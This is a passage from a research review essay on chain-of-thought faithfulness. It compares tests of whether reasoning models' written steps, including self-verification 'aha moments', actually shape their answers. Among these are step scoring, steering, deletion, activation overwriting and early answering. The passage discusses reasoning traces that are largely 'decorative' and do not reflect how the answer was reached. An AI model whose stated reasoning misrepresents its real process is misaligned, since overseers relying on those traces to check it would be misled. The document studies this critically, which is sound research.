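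A few steps had very large effects. In the AIME traces of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% scored above 0.7, while the average was about 0.03. Those 6.4% must contribute at least 0.028 to the average (2.3% × 0.7 plus 4.1% × 0.3), so the other 94% averaged close to zero.

Part of this concentration comes from how the score is calculated. Early in a trace, a model that has to answer immediately will usually be wrong, so the probability of its eventual answer is close to zero in all four conditions. The differences are then also close to zero, however useful the step is for later steps. A planning step that raised the probability from 0.1% to 0.5% in both contexts would make the answer five times as likely but score only 0.004. This is probably one reason later steps tended to score higher, both in Zhao and colleagues' results and in the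 replication.

The 0.005 threshold is also a choice. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reported that between 30% and 60% of steps had "minimal causal impact", but a different threshold would have given different percentages. Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that steps scoring up to 0.03 behave much like steps scoring zero, which would make the decorative share larger. But a step above the threshold doesn't necessarily have a large effect. In the replication, 35.1% of DeepSeek-V3.1's steps scored 0.005 or less and 5.0% scored 0.7 or more. About 60% were in between, so it would be misleading to say either that most of the steps were decorative or that only a few percent mattered.

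In the first version, Zhao and colleagues argued that models don't depend on their traces more when problems are harder, because scores on AIME had much the same distribution as scores on easier mathematics. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) seems to contradict them. It measures how a step changes the model's chance of success when the model rewrites the rest of the trace, and finds that responses to AIME problems almost always contain at least one consequential step, while responses to GSM8K and MATH-500 contain one less often.

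Both findings can be true, because one is about the share of steps that matter and the other is about whether a response contains any. If 6.4% of steps have a large effect, a trace of 100 steps will have about six of them, but a trace of ten steps may well have none. Models tend to write longer traces for hard problems, so those traces could contain a larger number of important steps without a higher proportion of them.

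### Self-verification steps

Zhao and colleagues ask in their paper's title whether aha moments can be fake. In the first version of the paper, about 12% of the self-verification steps written by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 21% of those written by the 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored below 0.005, which makes them decorative by this measure. The remaining steps may not have mattered much either, since a step that scored 0.01 would be among them.

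One of the low-scoring checks comes from a problem about cutting the corners off a square to make a regular octagon. The model had found a side length of $10\sqrt{2}-10\approx 4.142$ and rounded it to 4.14. It then wrote "Wait, but let me compute $10\sqrt{2}-10$ more accurately", calculated the value to seven decimal places, and rounded it to 4.14 again. Every step of this check scored below 0.005. The check plausibly had no effect on the answer, because the model already had more digits than the problem asked for.

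Thinking Machines found much higher shares of decorative checks. Its team scored traces from three newer models on 50 MATH-500 problems each:

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 58% | 60% | 70% |
| Steps per problem | 31.7 | 27.1 | 11.3 |
| All steps scoring 0.005 or less | 59.3% | 55.1% | 35.1% |
| Self-verification steps scoring 0.005 or less | 56.5% | 54.7% | 36.3% |

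In all three models, self-verification steps were decorative about as often as steps in general. The shares differed by one to three percentage points, which is too little to be meaningful with only 113 to 137 self-verification steps per model. Thinking Machines concludes that self-verification is "often fake", but if so, the same is true of steps in general. The results give no reason to be especially suspicious of a step because it begins with "Wait".

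All these shares are probably too high as well. Zhao and colleagues track the probability of the model's own answer, but Thinking Machines tracks the probability of the correct one. When a model gets a problem wrong, the correct answer is likely to have a very low probability throughout the trace, so almost every step will score near zero regardless of how the model used it. Thinking Machines found such scores on these problems and took them as a sign that the model never settled on a workable approach.

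Many of the decorative steps could come from unsolved problems. If every step on those problems scored near zero and all traces were equally long, the decorative share on the solved problems would be only about 30% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for Qwen3.6-27B and 7% for DeepSeek-V3.1. These estimates are rough, but they show how much the result depends on which answer the experimenter tracks. The low solve rates may be due to the recipe's default limit of 4,096 tokens, which could cut off longer traces.

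Thinking Machines attributes the gap between its figures and the original 12% and 21% to how it divides traces. Its program starts a new step at words like "So" and "Wait", which can separate "Wait, let me re-check" from the calculation that follows. This may explain part of the gap, but Zhao and colleagues divide traces into sentences, which would often separate the two as well. The models, the problems and the cue also differed, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

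### Sentences without numbers

The sentences that made aha moments famous are hard to score by this method. "Wait, let me try another way" contains no numbers to alter, so the experimenters delete it instead. Deletion is a milder intervention than altering a figure, which gives the model false information that can lead it to a wrong answer. A remark like this also has most of its effect by changing what the model writes next, which early answering prevents.

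If the model already gives its answer a probability of 0.998 before the remark, the remark can raise that probability by at most 0.002. The opening words of a reflection are therefore almost certain to get a low score when the model already has an answer, and that score is weak evidence about whether the reflection as a whole was useful.

For commonsense questions, Zhao and colleagues altered the meaning of steps instead of their numbers, using GPT-5 to write subtle distortions. One question asked where to find magazines alongside other printed works, and GPT-5 changed a step to say that train stations, rather than bookstores, are designed to sell books and periodicals. Scores were again mostly low, with a few high ones, so the general pattern does not depend on changing numbers. However, this test covers short arguments about everyday facts, not changes of approach in a long mathematics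 trace.

### When a check contradicts its context

The most direct evidence about decorative checks comes from an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers before low-scoring checks but left the checks themselves correct. The models' right answers always became wrong, even though the checks could contain ample information to reach the right answer.

This is good evidence that these checks did not protect the models from errors in earlier steps, at least when the models had to answer immediately. It is weaker evidence that the checks did nothing in the original run, where each check agreed with the context and the model may have used both. After the alteration, one correct passage contradicts many incorrect ones. The model may then use the incorrect figures because there are more of them, even if the check had added to its confidence in the original run.

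The necessity test creates the opposite conflict, with a correct context and an incorrect check. If the answer stays the same there too, the check doesn't outweigh the rest of the trace in either direction. This doesn't show that the model ignored the check. Someone who has added up a bill three times and got the same total won't change it because a fourth attempt comes out differently, but the second and third may still have reassured them.

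An unchanged answer can also mean that the model detected the alteration. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the traces of four models and let the models continue. On grade-school problems, three models distilled from R1 gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the trace left the error uncorrected. They explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. In one example, the trace ended with an answer of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18.

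Phan and colleagues checked whether the models had solved the problem again after finishing the trace. They hid the question, leaving the models only the corrupted trace, and still found right answers after wrong conclusions. They attribute these to a hidden ability to detect errors. Without planted errors, however, the models turned a wrong conclusion into a right answer in at most 1.9% of all cases, though they also reached few wrong conclusions.

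Phan and colleagues' models could write a full response after the trace, which gave them more room to repair an error than a cue like "The final result is" does. Silent correction is therefore probably less common when researchers compute the True-Thinking Score. When it does occur, a step will look decorative even though the model processed it well enough to find the error.

### Steering a model towards or away from a step

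Zhao and colleagues also tried to change how much a model relies on a step without changing the text. As a model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, its internal activations. The team averaged the activations at the end of steps that scored 0.9 or more and subtracted the average for steps that scored zero:

$$v=\mu_{\text{high}}-\mu_{\text{zero}}.$$

They call $v$ the TrueThinking direction. Adding it to the activations of every token in a step should make the model rely on that step more, and subtracting it should make the model rely on the step less.

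The engagement test uses cases where the model answers correctly both before a step and after an altered version of it, so the planted error has no effect. The team adds $v$ to the altered step and counts how often the answer becomes wrong. The disengagement test uses cases where the altered step makes a correct answer wrong. The team subtracts $v$ and counts how often the correct answer returns.

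For comparison, the team steered the models with random directions of the same size. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped, using the layer that worked best for each method. The non-random directions came from AMC problems, so the MATH and AIME results also test whether they carry over to other problems. Qwen and Llama are the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models distilled from R1.

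| Problems | Model | Engagement, random | Engagement, TrueThinking | Disengagement, random | Disengagement, TrueThinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | Qwen | 4.0 | 55.0 | 26.9 | 55.7 |
| AMC | Llama | 3.5 | 17.6 | 20.6 | 35.3 |
| AMC | Nemotron | 4.5 | 35.7 | 45.5 | 54.5 |
| MATH | Qwen | 2.0 | 49.8 | 30.2 | 69.2 |
| MATH | Llama | 5.0 | 14.0 | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| MATH | Nemotron | 21.5 | 59.5 | 44.6 | 56.3 |
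| AIME | Qwen | 1.5 | 55.5 | 21.4 | 53.6 |
| AIME | Llama | 2.5 | 38.0 | 29.4 | 47.1 |
| AIME | Nemotron | 6.5 | 39.0 | 76.5 | 91.2 |

The engagement results are more impressive. Random directions rarely made an answer wrong, so the TrueThinking direction had a more specific effect than just disturbing the model. But the test counts any wrong answer as a success. A better test of whether the model used the planted error would check for the particular wrong answer that the error implies.

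In the disengagement test, random directions often restored the right answer too, perhaps because almost any disturbance to a step's activations makes the wrong figure in it harder for the model to read. Zhao and colleagues describe the effect of their direction as far stronger than that of random ones. That is fair for Qwen, where the difference was 29 to 39 points, but for the other two models it was only 6 to 18 points.

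Attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to take information from earlier tokens, provides further evidence. Attention weights show how much each token contributes. Adding the TrueThinking direction raised attention to the step by 193% on average, and subtracting it lowered attention by 32.3%. Changing the attention weights directly usually had a much weaker effect in the engagement test, so the direction seems to do more than increase attention to a step.

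It is less clear that the direction represents "thinking". High-scoring steps tend to come late in a trace, and many probably state a result that the model can copy into its answer. The direction could encode something closer to "this sentence contains the answer" than "work through this sentence". Either signal would make the model follow the numbers in a step.

The researchers then applied the direction to self-verification. They collected cases in which earlier steps were wrong and a low-scoring check was right, but the model still gave the wrong answer. When they added the direction to the check, the model gave the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases, depending on the layer.

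So the correct information in an ignored check was often available to the model, which could use it after a small change to its activations. "Decorative" therefore describes how a model processes a step on a particular occasion, because steering can make the same sentence in the same trace functional. Zhao and colleagues present the result as proof that such control is possible, and they note that a better steering direction may exist.

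The steering experiments also support the decision to measure sufficiency. When the team picked high-scoring steps by necessity alone, the resulting direction flipped 10.0% and 41.6% of answers in two tests on MATH. The direction obtained using the full score flipped 38.0% and 62.5%.

### Removing low-scoring steps

If low-scoring steps do nothing, a model should perform about as well without them. Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps in MATH traces from Nemotron3-Super-120B, removed some, and had the model answer from what was left. Accuracy dropped quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps first. When they started with the lowest-scoring ones, they could remove up to half of the steps and keep most of the accuracy. Removing 70% lowered accuracy somewhat more.

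The ranking therefore contains information about which steps a model uses when it reads a finished trace. It doesn't show that the model could have done without the other half of the steps when writing the trace. The remaining steps are the ones with the most influence on the answer, and if one of them is "So, the length is approximately 4.14", the model only has to copy a result that it originally wrote with all the removed steps in its context.

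Training on the shortened traces is a better test, because the model then has to write its own traces. The team removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from 300 MATH traces and fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on the result. They compared this with two other ways of training a model to be brief. TokenSkip uses a separate language model to remove unimportant tokens from the training traces, and ST-ICL trains the model on concise traces that the model itself wrote after seeing examples.

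| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| TokenSkip | 84% | 686 | 76% | 308 |
| ST-ICL | 79% | 496 | 79% | 324 |
| Low-scoring steps removed | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |

Zhao and colleagues' own token counts show that their method shortened reasoning traces on MATH by one-third, from 732 tokens to 488, although they write that the reduction was 66%. On GSM8K, the traces became 20% shorter.

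A one-third reduction with no loss of accuracy is still a good result. ST-ICL shortened the MATH traces by almost as much but lost nine points, which suggests that accuracy depends on what the training examples leave out. The 11-point gain on GSM8K is harder to interpret. The untrained model's 76% is low for such easy problems. A much smaller model distilled from R1 scored about 92% on them in the experiments on blocking "wait". Fine-tuning may have fixed an unrelated problem, such as how the model presented its answers.

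Zhao and colleagues suggest that the score could also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, to discourage steps that have little effect. Related rewards have had mixed results. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-4B on logic and number puzzles, with an extra reward for correct responses whose answers depended on the trace. They argue that deleting steps or planting errors changes the information in a trace, so a large effect may show only that the model is sensitive to missing or false information. When they used measures based on these changes as rewards, models wrote less informative traces, explored less and corrected themselves less.

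The model scored 41.8% on five unseen sets of puzzles when training rewarded only the final answer. Two extra rewards based on cutting the trace short lowered this to 34.2%, while one based on planted errors raised it slightly, to 43.0%. For their own measure, Yu and colleagues shuffle the steps without changing their content and compare the log-probability of the answer before and after. Using this measure as the extra reward raised the score to 46.8%.

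Yu and colleagues did not test the True-Thinking Score, but their objection applies to it, because altered numbers are false information. But shuffling can't replace the score, because it produces one figure for the whole trace and so can't identify which steps the answer depends on. A model may also depend heavily on a step without depending on where it appears.

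## Deleting, corrupting or overwriting steps: other tests and the problem of redundancy

The True-Thinking Score belongs to a family of tests in which researchers interfere with a model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set the pattern before reasoning models existed. A 175-billion-parameter assistant answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions with short arguments, about four sentences long. The team cut the arguments off after each sentence, planted a mistake in one sentence and let the model write the rest, or replaced the whole argument with dots. On algebra problems the argument changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of science questions it did so less than 10% of the time. Dots did not raise accuracy, so the model gained nothing from extra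 tokens alone. (Later work such as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single set of dots, because repeated filler gives less reliable results.)

Planted mistakes had more effect than truncation on all eight sets. This fits Yu and colleagues' objection that models are sensitive to false information as such. Truncation has side effects too. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that it can actively harm a model's performance. Lanham and colleagues point out that nobody independently knows how the model reaches its answers, which makes it hard to say how much weight each test deserves.

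### One sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, reduce the idea to a test that anyone can run through a model's public interface for one or two dollars per task. They ask a model to think step by step, split its reply into sentences, and then send the question back many times with part of the reply attached. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that restore the original answer when the model sees only that sentence and the question. This definition of sufficiency is looser than Zhao and colleagues' because the model doesn't see corrupted steps alongside the sentence.

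The first version, from March 2026, covered ten models and four tasks: judging whether a review is positive, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), sorting news by topic, and medical exam questions. A retitled revision in April, *The illusion of reasoning* (2026), had 13 models, and the latest version has 16 models and six tasks. This table gives a selection of results from the first and latest versions, in percent:

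| Model | Task | Accuracy | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Reviews | 96.6 | 0.1 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 94.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | Reviews | 93.0 | 14.8 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | Medicine | 93.4 | 1.7 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mathematics | 93.2 | 3.6 | 93.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Reviews | 89.7 | 37.1 | 60.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Mathematics | 78.7 | 28.4 | 70.5 |
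| Kimi-K2.5 | News topics | 67.2 | 39.0 | 61.0 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | Mathematics | 43 | 88.7 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Medicine | 41.6 | 64.6 | 22.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | News topics | 78.4 | 84.0 | 20.0 |

In the first version of Basu and Chakraborty's paper, deleting a sentence rarely changed the answer for most of the models. GPT-5.4, for example, explained at some length why the review "very, very slow" was negative, but it gave the same verdict when any one sentence was removed and when it saw any one sentence alone. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative. By contrast, their latest version reports necessity of 91% to 93% on GSM8K for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

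The paper's explanation changed along with the models. The first version treated MiniMax-M2.5 as the clearest exception and credited training objectives in general. The latest version names reinforcement learning on reasoning as the critical difference. The R1 distills are awkward evidence for that, because they did not go through reinforcement learning themselves.

The replies in this study are also much shorter than the traces that made aha moments famous. Claude's replies in mathematics averaged 2.8 sentences, which leaves little room for the model to write "Wait" and reconsider.

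### High scores that don't depend on the steps

A model that relies on its reasoning should give its original answer more often with all but one of its sentences than with only one, but the models with high necessity mostly didn't. MiniMax's replies in mathematics averaged almost 12 sentences, yet it gave its original answer in 71.6% of tests with one sentence missing and in 70.5% with only one sentence present. For Kimi on news topics, both figures were 61.0%. For Nemotron in mathematics, they were 11.3% and 11.1%. The 70-billion-parameter R1 distill matched its original topic in 16% of tests with one sentence missing and 20% with only one present. Random guessing among the four topics would have matched it about 25% of the time.

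Dependence on particular steps seems unlikely to have produced these numbers. A simpler explanation is that the second prompt often failed to get a readable answer. An R1 distill may well start a new trace when it sees the question again, and a scoring program that looks for the last topic or number could then pick up a stray one. Basu and Chakraborty had already found one fault of this kind in their program for news topics. Correcting it lowered Claude's measured necessity on that task from 73% to 3.5%.

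Their results for six small open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, look more like real dependence on the steps. In mathematics, these models kept their answer in about 45% of tests that removed one sentence, but in only 14% of tests that left a single sentence in place. One problem asks what Janet earns if her ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses 7, and she sells the rest at $2 each. Without the subtraction step in its reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B answered $32 instead of $18, presumably because it multiplied all 16 eggs by $2.

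A second study gives further reason to doubt the high figures. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) redacted one step at a time for 100 questions from the same medical dataset. Only about 10% of the redactions changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer, and the shares for ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus were similar. Gemini scored 89%, more than twice its accuracy in Basu and Chakraborty's test.

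Removing steps slightly lowered accuracy for all three models in the study by Afolabi and colleagues. They also conclude that removal improved answers more often than it harmed them, but this compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to begin with.

### Two copies are enough

The low scores have a different problem, which is that a deleted result may survive in another step, as with the two calculations of 37 × 24. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved the egg problem in seven sentences, and the last three only restated the earlier ones, so $18 is still there whichever sentence the experimenter deletes.

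Even a two-sentence trace can hide the model's dependence on what it wrote. Claude solved the same problem by writing that 9 eggs remain and then that 9 × $2 = $18. If the second sentence is deleted, the model has only one easy multiplication left to do, and if the first is deleted, the answer is still in the prompt. Both sentences score zero, so the test doesn't show whether Claude needed to write them.

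This objection applies especially to reflections. A check that confirms an answer repeats it, so the answer remains in the trace when an experimenter deletes the check. A deletion test will therefore nearly always classify a confirming check as decorative, even if the check would have caught an error had there been one.

Basu and Chakraborty reply to the objection that a model combining information from several steps could not recover its answer from a single one. This is a fair point about GPT-5.4 and short reviews, where one word often determines the answer, but it is weaker in mathematics, because a step can contain the final answer. The prompt also includes the question, so a model that can solve the problem unaided will recover its answer when given any sentence, relevant or not. Running the test with only the question would show how much of the sufficiency comes from the question.

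They also argue that necessity this low would require an implausible number of redundant routes to the answer. This follows if the model picks one of $k$ routes at random and sticks to it even when one of its steps is missing. A deletion would then break the chosen route about $1/k$ of the time, so necessity of 0.1% would imply around a thousand routes. But a model that reads whatever text remains can switch to another route. If a result appears twice, deleting either copy leaves the other, so necessity falls to zero with $k=2$.

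The same data could also come from a model that recomputes the result without writing anything. Some of the 16 models don't have to do this in a single pass. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, generates a hidden trace before each answer, so it can work through the whole problem again each time the experimenters send the problem back. Low necessity and high sufficiency therefore fit a model that didn't use its steps, a model that used one of two copies of a step, and a model that used a step but could replace it when asked again.

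Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their estimates of decorative reasoning may be upper bounds. The latest version of their paper adds a useful comparison with the model's answers without reasoning. They now call reasoning "scaffolding" instead of decorative if it raises accuracy by more than 20 points but no more than 20% of its steps are necessary. Such reasoning matters as a whole, although few of its steps matter individually.

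### Deleting steps in groups

A direct test for redundancy is to remove the copies together. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, start with a full trace, delete the step whose loss does the least harm, reassess the remaining steps, and repeat. They stop when deleting any remaining step would change the answer. If a trace contains two copies of a result, the procedure can delete one, but the other then becomes necessary.

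Across six benchmarks and four models, including GPT-5, this procedure removed 46% of steps on average. It removed more on easy problems (58%) than on hard ones (34%). More than half of the steps remained, though the procedure could have deleted them all if they had all been decorative. This is good evidence that a trace can contain both a lot of surplus text and steps that the model uses when it reads the trace back.

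The order of deletion also mattered. The table shows how often the model kept its answer after losing 40% of its steps, averaged over four of the benchmarks:

| How the researchers chose the steps | Answers kept |
|---|---|
| At random | 57% |
| Lowest scores first, with each step scored once | 77% |
| Lowest scores first, with scores updated after each deletion | 84% |

The seven-point gap between the last two rows means that a step's importance depends on which other steps have already been removed. A test that deletes one sentence at a time from a full trace can't detect this.

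The results also conflict with Basu and Chakraborty's highest figures. Chowdhury and Manocha removed 57% of the steps from the 32-billion-parameter R1 distill's GSM8K traces while keeping 94% of its answers. If 91% of single deletions had changed the answer, the procedure could have removed only about one step from a nine-step trace.

The procedure allows a deletion only if the answer stays the same, so it should keep every answer, but it kept only 86% on average. Perhaps the models gave different answers when the researchers ran the shortened traces again. The traces were also short, at about ten steps even for AIME problems, so the study provides little evidence about traces with thousands of tokens of rechecking.

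### A horizon near the end of the trace

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt a step, cut off everything after it, and measure how far the model's confidence falls. They work with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The margin $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of its strongest competitor, divided by the typical spread of the model's logits so that different models are comparable. Their measure, Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD), is

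$$\text{NLDD}=\frac{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}\times 100.$$

If corrupting a step reduces the margin from 4 to 1, its NLDD is 75%. A negative value means the corruption made the model more confident in the right answer.

Measures based on probability, including the True-Thinking Score, can make a large change in a model's preference look small. Working with margins avoids this problem. For example, if a model choosing between two answers gives the right one a probability of 0.998, halving the margin lowers that probability only to about 0.957.

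Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, none trained to write long reasoning traces, on bracket matching, logic puzzles about invented creatures, and GSM8K mathematics problems. In mathematics, corruption removed about 96% of the margin for Llama and DeepSeek-Coder and 61.5% for Gemma. In the logic puzzles, Gemma was right 99% of the time but had an NLDD of −52.5%. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that the written steps distract Gemma from an answer it has already computed. The kind of corruption may also have contributed, because changing statements such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus" could push a model towards "False" when that is the right answer.

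The paper's best-known claim is that models have a "reasoning horizon" at 70% to 85% of the trace, after which steps have little effect or do harm. Its own figures fit this poorly, since the horizon falls in that range for only three of the nine combinations of model and task. For two others, the horizon is the last step, so no steps follow it. The horizon is at step 5 or 6 of 8 in mathematics, step 9 or 11 of 12 in bracket matching, and step 11 or 16 of 16 in the logic puzzles.

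Part of the finding also follows from how the horizon is defined. Ye and colleagues place it at the step with the largest average effect, so every later step must have a smaller one. They acknowledge that a low score can mean either that the model relies little on a step or that earlier steps were already enough. Redundancy could therefore produce the decline after the horizon even if the model used every step as it wrote the trace.

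### Overwriting a step with a known target

In most of these tests, as in Zhao and colleagues' steering experiment, any change of answer counts as evidence that the model used the step, even if the intervention only confused it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoid this problem by predicting the exact wrong answer a model should give if it uses the altered step.

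Their tasks are chains of two to six lookups among made-up names. Suppose the model is told that Blick's teacher is Dorv, Dorv's friend is Sennet and Tarn's friend is Murl, and is asked for the friend of Blick's teacher. It writes "Step 1: Dorv" and then answers Sennet. The experimenters also run a version in which Blick's teacher is Tarn, and save the model's internal activations as it writes "Tarn". They then overwrite the activations for "Dorv" in the original run with the saved ones, leaving the text unchanged. If the model uses the content of Step 1, it should now answer Murl.

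Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of these tests. When the experimenters put the same activations at a random position, it did so in 11.3%. Overwriting after the model had answered never changed anything, as expected. These results are strong evidence that the model used the particular content of most of its stated steps.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also ran an ordinary text-editing test on the same items, replacing "Dorv" with "Tarn" in the trace and letting the model continue. The answer changed to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. In matched comparisons, the answer changed only after the text edit for 111 items and only after the overwriting for 14. The gap between the two methods was widest for chains of two lookups (20.2 points) and narrowest for chains of six (6.6 points). They conclude that text editing overstates how much a model's steps matter, especially on easy problems.

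The gap may arise partly because the experimenters overwrote the activations at only one layer, so later tokens could still pick up the original name from earlier layers. Even when they overwrote the underlying fact in the prompt, which should change every answer, the predicted answer appeared only 83% of the time. The two tests also measure slightly different things. A step is functional if changing the written name changes the answer, whether or not the model got the name by rereading its own text.

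The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps. Overwriting produced the predicted answer in 54.8% of its tests overall, falling from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. Lanham and colleagues had found the reverse, with larger models depending less on their reasoning. The tasks probably explain the difference, since a larger model can often answer an easy science question directly, but no model can recall from training who teaches Blick. These chains also contain few spare copies and no reflections, so the high rates don't carry over to a mathematics trace full of rechecks.

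### Erasing knowledge and concepts

If a model can fill in a deleted step from memory, experimenters can try to erase that memory as well. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, adjust a model's weights to erase the information in one reasoning step, then ask the question again without a reasoning trace. With four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, erasing key steps often changed the answer. When the altered models wrote new reasoning, it supported different answers, which suggests that the erasure affected more than which answer letter they chose. The steps with the most effect were often not the ones that people found most plausible as explanations.

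This method comes closer than deletion to addressing the problem of recomputation, but it tests only whether the model's direct answer depends on the knowledge that a step expresses. The written step plays no part in producing that answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may have another valid route to it. The method also suits steps that state facts better than reflections, since "Wait, let me re-check" contains no fact to erase.

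Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, intervene on concepts inside the model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each question, they find the features that are active both when the model answers directly and when it answers after a trace. They then remove these shared features and measure how much the probability of the answer falls.

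Across five models and four datasets, removing shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of features active in only one of the two cases. But removing the strongest features, whether shared or not, lowered it slightly more than removing the shared ones, so the shared features may matter mainly because they are strong. Some probably represent the answer, which is the same in both cases by design. The main version of the test also removes features from the direct answer, which has no trace. The results show that a model's direct and reasoned answers draw on some of the same internal features, but not that the trace contributed anything, and they can't be used to identify a functional step.

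### The tests side by side

Corrupting steps generally makes them look more important than deleting them does. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini tested eleven frontier models with a mixture of planted errors and deletions, and the answer was unaffected in only about a fifth of trials. In Basu and Chakraborty's deletion test, most models' answers were hardly ever affected. Deletion tends to miss steps that have a substitute, and corruption can add an influence that the original step never had, so a figure from either kind of test means little unless the method is stated.

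| Test | What the experimenter changes | What counts as an effect | Access needed | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation (Lanham and colleagues) | Cuts the trace after a step | A different answer | Text; control over the trace | Misses steps that only help later ones; the cut itself can disrupt the model |
| Planted mistake (Lanham and colleagues) | Falsifies a step; the model writes the rest | A different answer | Text; control over the trace | Misses steps whose errors the model repairs; false information can mislead |
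| Filler (Lanham and colleagues) | Replaces the whole trace with dots | Accuracy compared with no trace | Text; control over the trace | Can't identify steps; unfamiliar text can lower accuracy |
| Single deletion (Basu and Chakraborty) | Removes one sentence and asks again | A different answer | Public interface | Misses duplicated or recomputed results; unreadable answers look like dependence |
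| Group deletion (Chowdhury and Manocha) | Removes steps until no more can go | The size of the remaining core | Text; ideally probabilities | Core depends on the order of deletion; misses recomputed results |
| True-Thinking Score (Zhao and colleagues) | Alters numbers in a step and its context | A change in the answer's probability | Probabilities | Misses early steps and changes of approach |
| NLDD (Ye and colleagues) | Corrupts a step and cuts the rest | A smaller logit margin | Logits | Confuses an idle step with one that earlier steps made redundant |
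| Overwriting (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane) | Replaces a step's activations | The predicted wrong answer | Weights and activations | Misses information that bypasses the altered layer; needs specially built tasks |
| Unlearning (Tutek and colleagues) | Erases a step's content from the weights | A different direct answer | Weights, with training | Tests knowledge instead of text; can damage related knowledge |
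| Concept ablation (Wang and colleagues) | Removes features shared by direct and reasoned answers | A drop in the answer's probability | Activations and a sparse autoencoder | Can't identify steps; may remove the answer itself |

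## Stopping the trace early and reading activations: when the answer is settled

Researchers can avoid the side effects of altering or deleting steps by leaving the model's text unchanged and finding when the answer stops changing. They can stop the trace at many points and have the model answer immediately (early answering), or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the coming answer from the model's internal activations. Lanham and colleagues reasoned that if further steps no longer change the answer, the model had probably reached its conclusion before it wrote them.

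### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied early answering to three open reasoning models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. The problems came from MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. They made each model answer after every sentence of its trace and recorded the answer and the model's confidence in it, $p_i$.

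They sort the points in a trace into three stages, using a threshold halfway between the model's confidence with no trace and its confidence with the full one. Below the threshold, the model has no guess. Above it, the model has a mid-guess if its answer differs from the one it gives at the end, and a final guess if the two match. The commitment boundary is the sentence that brings the largest single rise in confidence:

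$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,(p_i-p_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a model's confidence is 0.20 with no trace and 0.98 with the full trace, so the threshold is 0.59. Partway through, the model would answer 38 with 0.70 confidence, a mid-guess. It then finds a mistake and its confidence falls to 0.40, but the next sentence raises it to 0.97 for a new answer, 40. That sentence is the commitment boundary because its rise of 0.57 is the largest in the trace.

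The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma's traces, depending on the problem set, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b's. From then on, confidence stayed above the threshold in every trace. Scalena and colleagues call the remaining steps "epiphenomenal", meaning they are a by-product with no effect on the answer.

Any series of confidence values has a largest rise, and if its position were random, it would fall at the midpoint on average. So a boundary near the middle of a trace isn't evidence by itself that the answer arrived in one step. The size of the rise is better evidence. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, the answer usually did arrive in one step, since the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest and most confidence values were close to either the no-trace level or the full-trace level.

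Before the boundary, many traces contained mid-guesses, answers the model would have given with fair confidence if stopped there but later dropped. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with mid-guesses averaged 688 tokens, and those that went directly to the final answer averaged 306. Separate attempts at the same problem also tended to pass through the same wrong guesses. This is good evidence that models revise their answers while they write, and that the revisions account for some of the length.

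### What the boundary owes to the design

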